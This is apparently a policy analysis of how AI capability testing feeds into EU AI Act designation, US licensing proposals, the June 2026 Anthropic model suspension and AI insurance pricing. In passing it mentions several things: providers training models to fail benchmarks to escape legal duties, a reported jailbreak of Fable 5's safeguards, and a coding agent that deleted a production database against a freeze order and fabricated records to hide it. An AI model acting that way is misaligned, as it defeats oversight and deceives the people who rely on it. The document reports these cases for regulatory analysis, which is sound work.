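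If the model is available to customers, the Commission can test it with the same access they have. For more access, it may need to use its power to evaluate models under Article 92. That article allows evaluations when a provider's documents are not enough to check its compliance. It also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, but there it refers to models "with systemic risk", so the start-up might argue that the Commission can't use this power until it has designated the model.

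Six months after designation, the start-up could ask for a reassessment based on new, objective and detailed reasons. It might argue that newer models had overtaken its own. Because the legal standard is relative, that could be a good argument even if the model was as good at hacking as before.

### A test of capability instead of compute

Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold or add benchmarks by delegated act. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how the Commission could use benchmarks. The paper is one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

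They would give each model a single score:

*S* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

Each *b* is the model's result on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of results that account for most of the differences between models. A model has high-impact capabilities if its score reaches a cutoff based on a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration and leave the choice of reference model to the authorities. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks would not have to take the remaining ones.

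The suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering. A worked example uses four of them and more than 30 models. The method depends on an earlier finding that three components account for 97 percent of the variation in benchmark results. This means models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a few tests can rank them fairly well.

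The method could easily miss the distilled model, which is an exception to that pattern. In an invented example with four equally weighted benchmarks, the reference model scores 70, 50, 70 and 90, averaging 70. The distilled model scores 62, 44, 66 and 96, averaging 67. It falls below the cutoff even though it is better at programming. None of the four benchmarks tests hacking. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, and that coding tests would not help assess biological capabilities.

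Because a low score would free a company from legal duties, the proposal includes measures against deliberate underperformance. If the authorities published the benchmarks, providers could assess their own models but could also train them to fail. The study suggests that private benchmarks might be needed to keep test questions out of training data. Keeping the benchmarks private would also make it harder to train a model to fail.

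Hobbhahn and colleagues want the authorities to update the benchmarks, the cutoff and the test procedures every six months. That now looks like good advice, because their list includes a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned as a measure of frontier coding ability four months after the study came out. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that by another three. If each update needed its own act, scrutiny could take the whole six months. A workable law would have to specify the method and let the AI Office replace the benchmarks.

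### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines since August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that providers with inadequate safety measures risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

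These powers came at a useful time. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that European regulators still depended on companies to offer access to their most advanced models. OpenAI had offered access to one, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, which the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested.

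The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered safety, security and independent evaluations, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents.

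As of early December 2026, no provider was known to have rebutted the presumption, and the Commission was not known to have designated a model below the threshold or changed the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act. A rebuttal could have succeeded without becoming public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not a list of those it has excused.

It would not be surprising if no provider had tried to rebut the presumption. The most direct rebuttal is that a model is not among the most advanced, and few companies want to put that in writing while telling customers the opposite. A provider must also meet the systemic-risk duties while it waits for a decision, so it may already have done much of the expensive work by the time its rebuttal is accepted.

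### Who bears the cost of weak measurement

The presumption let the EU impose duties in August 2025 on the basis of a compute figure alone, before anyone had agreed on a test for high-impact capabilities. A provider that thinks the figure is misleading has to find the money and expertise to prove it. This division of work is reasonable, since the provider knows the model best and can test it most cheaply.

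Below the threshold, the provider benefits from uncertainty. If the only evidence about the two hypothetical models were equally inconclusive tests, the translation company would have to meet the extra duties and the start-up would not. As training becomes more efficient, the Commission will have the burden of proof for more of the dangerous models. A lower threshold would move that burden back to providers but would also cover more harmless models.

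Most compute figures also come from the providers themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and their supporters warn that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

Shifting the burden to providers produces more evidence, but the Commission must still decide whether they used suitable tests and tried hard enough when evaluating their models. The AI Office is still working out how outsiders should check this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who would work inside AI companies for extended periods. Its questions include what access those evaluators need, who should judge whether they are qualified, and when a company may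 redact their findings.

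## Deciding whether a model may be trained or released

A company whose model falls under the EU's systemic-risk duties can normally keep selling it as long as the company meets those duties. Under a licensing law, an official must approve or reject a particular model, often before anyone outside the company has used it. The law has to give that official a criterion, such as "no serious help with biological weapons", a way to gather evidence about whether the model meets it, and a rule for what to decide when the evidence is inconclusive. While tests are as weak as they are now, this last rule will probably decide more applications than the criterion does.

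### Who has to prove what

Suppose evaluators can say only that the chance of a model being unacceptably dangerous is somewhere between 2 and 30 percent. The official's decision then depends on the burden of proof:

| Rule | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the chance is below 1 percent | Refuse | Tests that lower the top of the range from 30 percent to below 1 |
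| The government must show that danger is more likely than not | Allow | Evidence that raises the bottom of the range from 2 percent to above 50 |
| The official refuses if the chance is above 10 percent, and neither side has the burden | None possible | A narrower estimate |

Only the last rule needs a precise measurement. Under the other two, the official can decide with existing tests, but will treat nearly every advanced model alike. The license requirement works like a ban if developers have to prove safety, and hardly restricts anyone if the government has to prove danger.

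Which side should have the burden depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss from allowing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from refusing a safe one. Refusal is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If *D* is $1 billion and *L* is $99 billion, the official should refuse whenever *p* is above 1 percent. The usual civil standard of "more likely than not" makes sense only if both mistakes cost the same.

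Nobody knows *L* for a frontier model, but a rough estimate is sometimes enough to decide. With a range of 2 to 30 percent, refusal is right if *L* is more than 49 times *D*, and release is right if *L* is less than about 2.3 times *D*. If *L* falls between those multiples of *D*, the official needs a better test.

As with the EU presumption, the side that has the burden of proof also has the stronger reason to pay for that test.

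### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

Developers already make these decisions about their own models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI later designated Astra as Critical and launched it in September.

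Neither the doubt nor the later designation led OpenAI to withhold the model, because reaching a level in the framework mainly obliges the company to strengthen its safeguards. When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has reached a level, it chooses safeguards as if the model had, but it does not treat the doubt as a reason to block release. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies did the same with biological risks in 2025.

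An official told that a developer "cannot rule out" a danger would have to ask why. The model might have come close to the threshold on a good test. It might have solved every task in a test too easy to show its limit. Or the developer might never have run the decisive test. The phrase fits all three of these very different situations without giving a probability.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety testing document released with the model, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. An official could accept the CB-1 finding with little checking, since the company was admitting something against its own interest. The CB-2 finding would need much closer checking because it is a claim that the model lacks an ability.

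Both companies made their admissions in a system where admitting a danger leads to more safeguards rather than a refusal. If a law required the official to refuse any model whose developer "cannot rule out" a danger, developers would probably choose their words more carefully. The official would have to rely much more on independent tests.

### Three American proposals

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause itself requires no evaluation because it would apply regardless of test results.

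Enforcing the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence would require a lot of evaluation. The ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and those that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could arguably use that definition against models already on sale. Experts will also disagree about whether someone could "easily" modify a model, which is a question about elicitation. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid.

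Sanders and Casar also want the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. Testing can't fully confirm that a capability is gone, because a model might still have it even if it never appears in the tests.

By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would by default let developers release models above 10²⁶ operations without a license, though they would have reporting duties. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order could also cover training and internal use.

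A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this means only the risk has to be imminent, so a danger that exists today would count even if it might take two years to cause a disaster.

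Emergency orders would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. It would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would then have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding that stated its factual basis. It would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

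The bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting, where agencies can suspend a company based on adequate evidence, the term means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the government would have the burden of proof but could meet it fairly easily.

The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the department had published methods for judging the risk. The bill does not appear to require the department to publish any. A department that wanted more discretion could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing its methods, which is the wrong incentive for a law that depends on good evaluation.

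Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

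Anthropic would benefit from a law that requires the government to go to court before blocking a model, because the model would stay on sale while the judge decides. If the developer has to sue instead, the model stays off the market in the meantime. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a report that Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in a separate Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a later proposal from those talks, under which the government could block a release and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

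None of the three proposals had made much progress by the autumn. In early September, LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23, although the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, and in November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to persuade the Congress elected in November.

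### One finding under each proposal

In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that a model had Critical hacking ability. Suppose the company wants to release that model with safeguards.

| Proposal | Who has to prove what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody during the pause, since no test result lifts it | Blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, with adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Allowed unless the department steps in, which it could probably do for up to 45 days |
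| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, which must persuade a federal judge | Probably allowed |

Once the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ended, the result would depend on the new agency's rules. If those rules required the developer to show that it had removed the model's ability to carry out unauthorized attacks, a finding of "cannot rule out" would be close to an admission of failure.

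Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would want to know how likely an attack was, who might attempt one and whether the safeguards would stop them. The August finding covers none of these points. The later designation would help the government by establishing that the model had the ability, but the government would still have to show that this could soon lead to harm above the stated levels despite the safeguards.

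The draft's effect also depends on what the judge has to find. If the department only has to show that a serious risk probably exists, it could win with good evidence of a 2 percent chance of disaster. If the judge reads the law as requiring that the disaster itself be probable, the department would almost never win. Legislators could settle this by stating how probable the disaster must be, but someone would then have to measure that probability for each model.

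The FRONTIER Act has a different problem, which the Opus 5.5 findings expose. Its definition covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and excludes information that anyone can get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Much of what CB-1 concerns, such as how people have made known weapons, is in books and papers. Anthropic could therefore argue that some of the help its model gives falls outside the definition, even after finding that the help was significant. The government could reply that people can't get help troubleshooting a failed experiment from published sources. There would be much less to dispute about a novel weapon, because nobody has published the method for making it.

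The exclusion also settles part of the dispute over what to compare a model with, because a developer could not use it by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same information. It is less clear whether help counts as "publicly available" under the first part of the definition when a rival's model provides it, so a developer might make the same argument there.

### The June 2026 suspension

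In June 2026, the US government made something close to a licensing decision about two closely related Anthropic models, without a licensing law. Mythos 5 was very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic had restricted it to a small group of partners. Fable 5 was a version with additional safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

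The department did state a legal criterion. According to Mayer Brown, its letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule against exports that carry an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But a developer can't tell from the word "unacceptable" how much risk may remain, or what it would have to show to get the model back.

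The evidence was even harder to assess. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a possible jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order and found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report demonstrated.

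That is Anthropic's account, and the company had an incentive to play the problem down. But according to Duncan, the government had given no official explanation six days after the order. Four House members from both parties asked the department what analysis it had done and whether Anthropic's models were different from others. A licensing official would normally have to answer both questions before refusing an application.

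Two kinds of test could have narrowed the dispute. In a safeguard evaluation, independent testers would have tried the jailbreak on Fable many times, on different software, to see how much of Mythos's ability it unlocked. An uplift comparison would have run the same tasks on GPT-5.5 and other available models. If those models did equally well, suspending only Anthropic's would have protected very little. Current methods can handle both tests, because each measures whether a model can perform a task whose results a computer can largely check.

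Without published reasons, it was also hard to rule out other motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that some observers therefore suspected the government of targeting the company. Test results that outsiders could check would have been a good answer to that suspicion.

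On June 26, the government relaxed the order by exempting certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed that the partners were US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which stayed offline because anyone could use it. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for users the government knew. This odd sequence makes sense if officials trusted their knowledge of the users more than any measurement of the safeguards.

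On June 30 the department dropped the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then the episode had affected the rest of the industry. Mayer Brown reports that, at the government's request, another developer was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

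In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June order "a de facto licensing regime" and argues that it was a serious problem even if the decision was right, because officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI models and Anthropic got no due process. He wants Congress to start building federal expertise now, because an agency can't acquire it in the days or months after a dangerous model appears.

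Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could still have suspended both models for those 18 days. It could have done so by provisional order, without a technical assessment, and the suspension would have ended before the 30 days allowed for deciding on a hearing ran out. But the order would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would end the suspension, so Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

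### The cost of each mistake

Anthropic warned that the standard behind the June order would essentially halt all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. That is probably right if the standard was that testers must find no way past a model's safeguards, because they keep finding them. A workable standard would have to specify how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how reliably it works and how that ability compares with what people can already get elsewhere.

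If the suspension was a mistake, the harm it did was large and easy to see. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and some of them used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Duncan adds that the order weakened trust abroad in the reliability of American AI systems. If the government had wrongly left the models online, the harm might have been much greater but harder to trace, because a company that discovers a break-in seldom knows which model the attacker used.

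Officials can often reduce both kinds of error by waiting for a better test. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cost $20 billion. The expected loss from immediate release is then $1 billion. Wrongly refusing a safe model costs $2 billion. A month's delay costs $300 million and allows time for a test that catches 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones.

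The test would prevent $600 million of expected harm. It would cost $300 million in delay and $190 million in wrongful refusals (0.95 × 0.1 × $2 billion), for a net gain of $110 million. If it caught 90 percent of dangerous models, the gain would rise to $410 million, but if it caught fewer than about half, the test would cost more than it saved. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a license requirement with a poor test can be worse than no requirement.

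The calculation treats a refusal as permanent, which it usually isn't. Under the 90-day limit in the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken refusal would come up for review within months. A mistaken release of an open-weight model can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. That is a good reason to put more of the burden on developers who want to publish a model's weights than on those who sell access through their own servers and can withdraw it.

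### Challenging a refusal in court

A company that is refused a license can usually ask a court to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the data led to its decision. In another case that year, it told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A refusal based on weak tests can therefore survive in an American court if the agency admits the tests are weak and explains why the remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

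That explanation is much easier to give if the statute puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as American law does for reactor licenses. The official can then refuse without good measurements, and in court only has to show that the developer's evidence left a serious question open. If the government has the burden, a court may overturn the refusal because the same tests were inconclusive.

The June order was vulnerable mainly because of the law it relied on. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers. Export-control law exempts most of the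 department's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has little chance to argue that the evidence was insufficient. The court may also have nothing left to decide, because the restrictions have ended.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could no longer take that route. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, officials could use only the bill's own emergency orders, and a developer could challenge any other measure in court. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The government could therefore suspend a model for up to 45 days on weak evidence and let the order lapse without a judge ever examining that evidence.

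## Pricing insurance without a loss history

An insurer has to set a price for covering a model, while a licensing official only has to approve or refuse it. If the price is too low, the insurer may be unable to pay its claims, and if it is too high, careful companies won't buy. In most kinds of insurance, the record of past claims (the loss history) keeps prices roughly right, but AI insurance has almost no such record. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no published loss data for any of the AI products it examined. Two of the best-known sellers, Armilla and AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), had been selling AI liability policies for less than two years.

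### How a premium is built

If *E* is the expected loss, *R* is the load an insurer adds for uncertainty and *x* is the share of the premium that goes to expenses and profit, the premium is

*P* = (*E* + *R*) / (1 − *x*)

Much of the load pays for capital, the money an insurer keeps in reserve for bad years. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 million claim, so the expected loss per policy is $500,000. If the claims are independent, the insurer will have about 10 a year and will have more than 19 in only about one year in 300. To pay 19 claims, it needs $450 million beyond the expected losses, or $450,000 per policy. If investors want a 10 percent yearly return on that money, the load for capital is $45,000 per policy. If 30 percent of the premium goes to expenses and profit, each customer pays about $779,000.

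### Defining the insured event

The underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms, first has to specify what the policy covers, but insurers have not agreed on what counts as AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* compares one policy form that refers to "human-defined objectives" with another that refers to "varying levels of autonomy". Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The underwriter then knows which model the testers should examine, but a customer who switches to a newer model may lose cover.

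AI agents make the definition harder, because insurance policies usually exclude harm that the customer causes on purpose. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. It then made up about 4,000 records that hid the deletion. Under a traditional policy, it is unclear whether this is an accident or a deliberate act. (Trout works for AIUC, so the report comes partly from a company that sells AI insurance.)

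Evaluation helps most when the insured event is a test result. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI vendors' guarantees to their customers that a model will perform at a stated level. If the model falls short, Munich Re covers the guarantee. To settle a claim, the parties mainly have to compare the measured performance with the stated level.

### Estimating frequency and severity

For errors in everyday use, the expected number of claims is the number of uses multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that lead to a claim. Suppose a customer-service agent answers 1 million questions a year and gets 1 in 1,000 seriously wrong. If 1 in 500 of those wrong answers leads to a claim, the insurer should expect two claims a year. If 1 in 50 does, it should expect 20. The insurer can get the number of questions from usage records and estimate the error rate with realistic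 tests, but it can learn the share of wrong answers that lead to claims only from experience.

Many published tests don't provide a useful error rate. Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, concluded that current evaluations were not designed for underwriting. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' models could fail together (quoted in Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Gallagher Re recommends testing with realistic and adversarial inputs, and repeating the tests as models change.

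The scores are also too similar to help an underwriter charge different customers different prices. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites examples from Gallagher Re's report, such as scores of about 95 percent on a graduate-level science test and 98 percent on a programming test. According to the report, one widely used set of benchmarks cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6. An insurer selling a $10 million policy could easily pay several times that, so the price of testing is probably not the main obstacle.

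Limited access to models may be a bigger problem. Pocock argued that insurers can't meaningfully price a model that nobody can evaluate independently, and gave Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as an example. That seems too strong, since insurers price many things they understand poorly. His prediction that they will charge extra for the uncertainty is more convincing.

Better tests can reveal large differences between similar products. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable and recent, but the results differed greatly, apparently because of the companies' safeguards. An underwriter could use such a test to offer companies with better safeguards lower premiums for covering copyright claims.

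Error rates can also change quickly. Trout and colleagues report an AIUC analysis of public data from 2023 to 2025, in which incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. If that is right, an underwriter who relied on the 2023 rate would have charged about five times too much per use in 2025. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but the data support basing premiums on how much a customer uses AI instead of on its revenue.

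Testing is much less useful for estimating severity, because the cost of an error depends on who relies on it. Trout and colleagues contrast two cases of false statements. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline less than a thousand dollars. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google, alleging that an AI search feature had made false claims that cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The same kind of test might catch both errors without showing that one would be thousands of times more expensive than the other.

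Insurers can deal with the lack of a loss history by limiting what they pay. Under a policy with a $5 million limit, the insurer doesn't need to know whether a claim could reach $20 million or $200 million.

### Losses that come together

The 1,000 policies in the earlier example were affordable because their claims were independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers depend on one model, which each year has a 1 percent chance of a fault that causes every claim at once. The expected loss is still $500,000 per policy. But the insurer must be able to pay $50 billion to survive the fault, so it needs $49.5 million of capital per policy beyond the expected loss. The load rises to $4.95 million and the premium to about $7.8 million, ten times what it was. Few customers would pay that for cover with an expected payout of $500,000.

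This is an extreme case, but AI customers do share suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses.

Gallagher Re found that current evaluations do not measure whether failures would be correlated across customers. Testers could partly measure this by running the same inputs through many customers' systems, counting how many fail together, and repeating the test whenever a supplier updates its model. They would still miss faults that nobody had thought to test for, and one of those may be the fault that makes many systems fail at once.

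*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes this dependence on a few models as the only new insurance problem AI has created. It found no product on the market that covers the resulting losses across the customers of many insurers.

### Limits and exclusions

An insurer that can't price a risk can leave it out of the policy. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings through July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force.

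Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions filed for general liability policies, but Rosanes says the count covers several kinds of commercial insurance. Neither figure shows how many customers have lost cover. The records are state by state, so a form that an insurer files in 40 states is presumably counted 40 times.

Under the broadest ISO exclusion form, an insurer can refuse claims for injury, property damage or advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A building contractor who used AI for a single cost estimate could have a later claim about the project refused. The insurer would not have to measure how much AI contributed to the loss, and the contractor would have to pay for the loss.

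*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no public position for most of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a position on 461 of them. Of those positions, 52.7 percent were claims to cover the threat, 27.5 percent were unclear and 19.7 percent were exclusions. The researchers counted marketing claims as cover, so the true share of covered threats is probably lower.

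A companion study compared this coverage with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data change, although the incident records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift seldom makes the news, so public records may miss it. But repeated testing can easily measure drift, and insurers may be covering what they can measure rather than what happens most often.

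### Errors that repeated testing can price

Insurers can price coverage for ordinary errors before paying any claims because these errors happen often enough for testers to count. Suppose a vendor sells a model that reads invoices and wants insurance that pays $20 for each one it misreads. Testers run 10,000 typical invoices and find 150 errors, a rate of 1.5 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.25 to 1.75 percent. For a customer with 1 million invoices a year, the expected loss is $300,000, with an interval of about $250,000 to $350,000.

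The main remaining risk is that next year's invoices will look different. An insurer can manage this by retesting during the year. Munich Re's public materials describe a similar arrangement, with premiums based on volume, a limit on each guarantee and regular reporting that can reveal a problem early.

AIUC insures a much wider range of failures, including data leaks and false statements by AI agents, with limits of up to $50 million. It ties this cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. An audit can find missing safeguards and test how often an agent fails. It is less informative about rare claims near the $50 million limit, so AIUC has to rely more on judgment to price them.

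### A catastrophe that has never happened

Suppose that eight frontier developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, those 40 developer-years are still compatible with a yearly rate near 7.5 percent per developer. They are also compatible with 1 in 10,000, or with a rate far below that. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, the expected yearly loss could be any of these:

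| Yearly chance per developer | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| 7.5 in 100 | $750 million |

Waiting for more data would hardly help. The eight developers would need to go 3,750 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000. Even then, the calculation assumes that next year's models are no more dangerous than past ones, the assumption that worries people most.

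An insurer could choose a figure in the middle and charge at least $100 million a year. A developer with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pay 100 times its expected loss and have good reason to refuse, while one with a rate of 7.5 percent would pay far less than its expected loss. If safe developers leave and dangerous ones stay, which insurers call adverse selection, the insurer loses money even though its estimate was reasonable for the industry as a whole.

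Evaluation could reduce adverse selection without producing a yearly rate. If tests showed that one developer's safeguards stopped far more attacks than another's, the insurer could charge the first developer less. Both premiums might still be badly wrong, but the careful developer would be less likely to drop its coverage.

Anthropic gave investors a similar account of the market in the IPO prospectus it submitted on October 26, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warned that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. More capital would solve the capacity problem but not the lack of expertise.

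The warning in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. It is better evidence about the insurance market, where Anthropic is a large customer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though the figure is disputed. Cover of $300 million would pay for 3 percent of a $10 billion catastrophe.

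### Scenarios, experts and catastrophe models

Insurers have sold cover for other disasters with very little loss history. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and airlines until governments stepped in. Insurers that returned to the market relied heavily on scenarios. Lloyd's of London, for example, has asked its insurers to calculate what they would lose if a two-tonne bomb exploded in Manhattan. An insurer can use this scenario without knowing how likely the bomb is. It adds up its policies on the buildings and people near the blast, and sells less cover there if the total is more than it can afford.

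The same method would work for AI. Suppose 1,200 of an insurer's 2,000 customers depend on one model, and the insurer imagines a faulty update that costs each of them $1 million. The insurer would owe $1.2 billion. If it can afford to lose only $600 million, it can cap its total payout for any one supplier's failure. Evaluators could make the scenario more realistic by introducing such a fault into copies of customers' systems and measuring how far the damage spreads.

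An insurer can't set a premium from a scenario alone, because it also needs a probability, which it can ask experts to estimate. In a structured elicitation, experts give ranges instead of single figures. They also answer test questions with known answers, so the organizers can give more weight to those whose ranges prove reliable. There are no past AI catastrophes to use as test questions. Experts could instead predict the results of upcoming evaluations, although someone who does that well might still be poor at predicting disasters.

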